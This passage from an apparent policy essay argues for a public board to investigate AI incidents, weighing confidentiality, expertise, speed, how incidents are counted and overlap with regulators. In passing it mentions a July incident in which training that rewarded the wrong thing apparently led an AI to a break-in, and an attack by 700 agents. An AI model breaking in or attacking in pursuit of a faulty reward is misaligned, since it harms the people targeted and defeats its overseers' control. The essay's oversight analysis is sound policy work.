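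Congress could also investigate AI companies using its existing subpoena power. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI firms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when someone suggested televised trials of technology executives, Markey joked about the forests needed to print all the subpoenas.

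Congressional committees can obtain documents that METR has no power to demand. But their members benefit from memorable confrontations, and an engineer testifying on live television has good reason to say as little as possible. Markey's bill is a better plan than the one he joked about. If Congress doesn't pass the current bills before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

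### Objections to a public board

Companies worry about exposing confidential information. A board could read sensitive records on the company's premises, as METR did at OpenAI. It should hear the company's objections before deciding for itself what to leave out of its public report. PolicyRisk notes that the AI Incident Reporting Act would protect reports from public disclosure. That is reasonable for a first report written in haste, but other developers could not learn from a board's findings if those were secret too.

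Expertise is a more serious problem, since AI companies pay far more than governments do. A board needs enough people who can tell when a company's answer is incomplete, though they don't need to be able to build an advanced model. It could borrow specialists for a few months at a time. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed pilot programme to bring experts into CISA from universities, national laboratories and private companies. Staff borrowed from companies would have conflicts of interest, so universities and national laboratories look like better sources.

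A public board would also be slow. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash, and the Cyber Safety Review Board took almost eight months to report on Microsoft. An AI developer can replace its main model several times in 20 months. But a board can publish urgent recommendations before its final report, as the NTSB did within five months of the explosion of TWA Flight 800. The final findings may also stay useful after the model is replaced if they identify problems in the company. A company in which nobody feels able to stop a test, for example, could have the same problem with its next ten models, even though a faulty reward disappears with the model it trained.

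Some critics doubt that there are enough comparable incidents to justify a permanent staff. The NTSB repeatedly investigates failures of the same kinds of aircraft, while AI incidents range from a false police tip to an attack by 700 agents. It is also unclear how to count AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeated failures of one model should count as one incident or many, and they found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses.

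A board that investigated only disasters might well have too little to do. Investigating near misses would give it more cases, and more chances to notice a pattern before anyone gets hurt. Covering cybersecurity as well as AI, as both bills do, would also give it more work. But a board full of hacking experts may treat every AI incident as a hack. In the July incident, they would probably have understood the break-in better than the training that encouraged it.

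Finally, a board could interfere with regulators' work. After one incident, a state emergency office, the EU's AI Office, a prosecutor and the board might all request the same transcripts from a company. They could share the transcripts, whose content doesn't depend on who will read them, but should share interviews less freely, because a witness who expects a prosecutor to see her answers will be more guarded. Aviation law is a partial model. It bars people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's reports as evidence. They can still obtain the underlying facts and use them to prove their case, but investigators don't have to write their reports with a lawsuit in mind.
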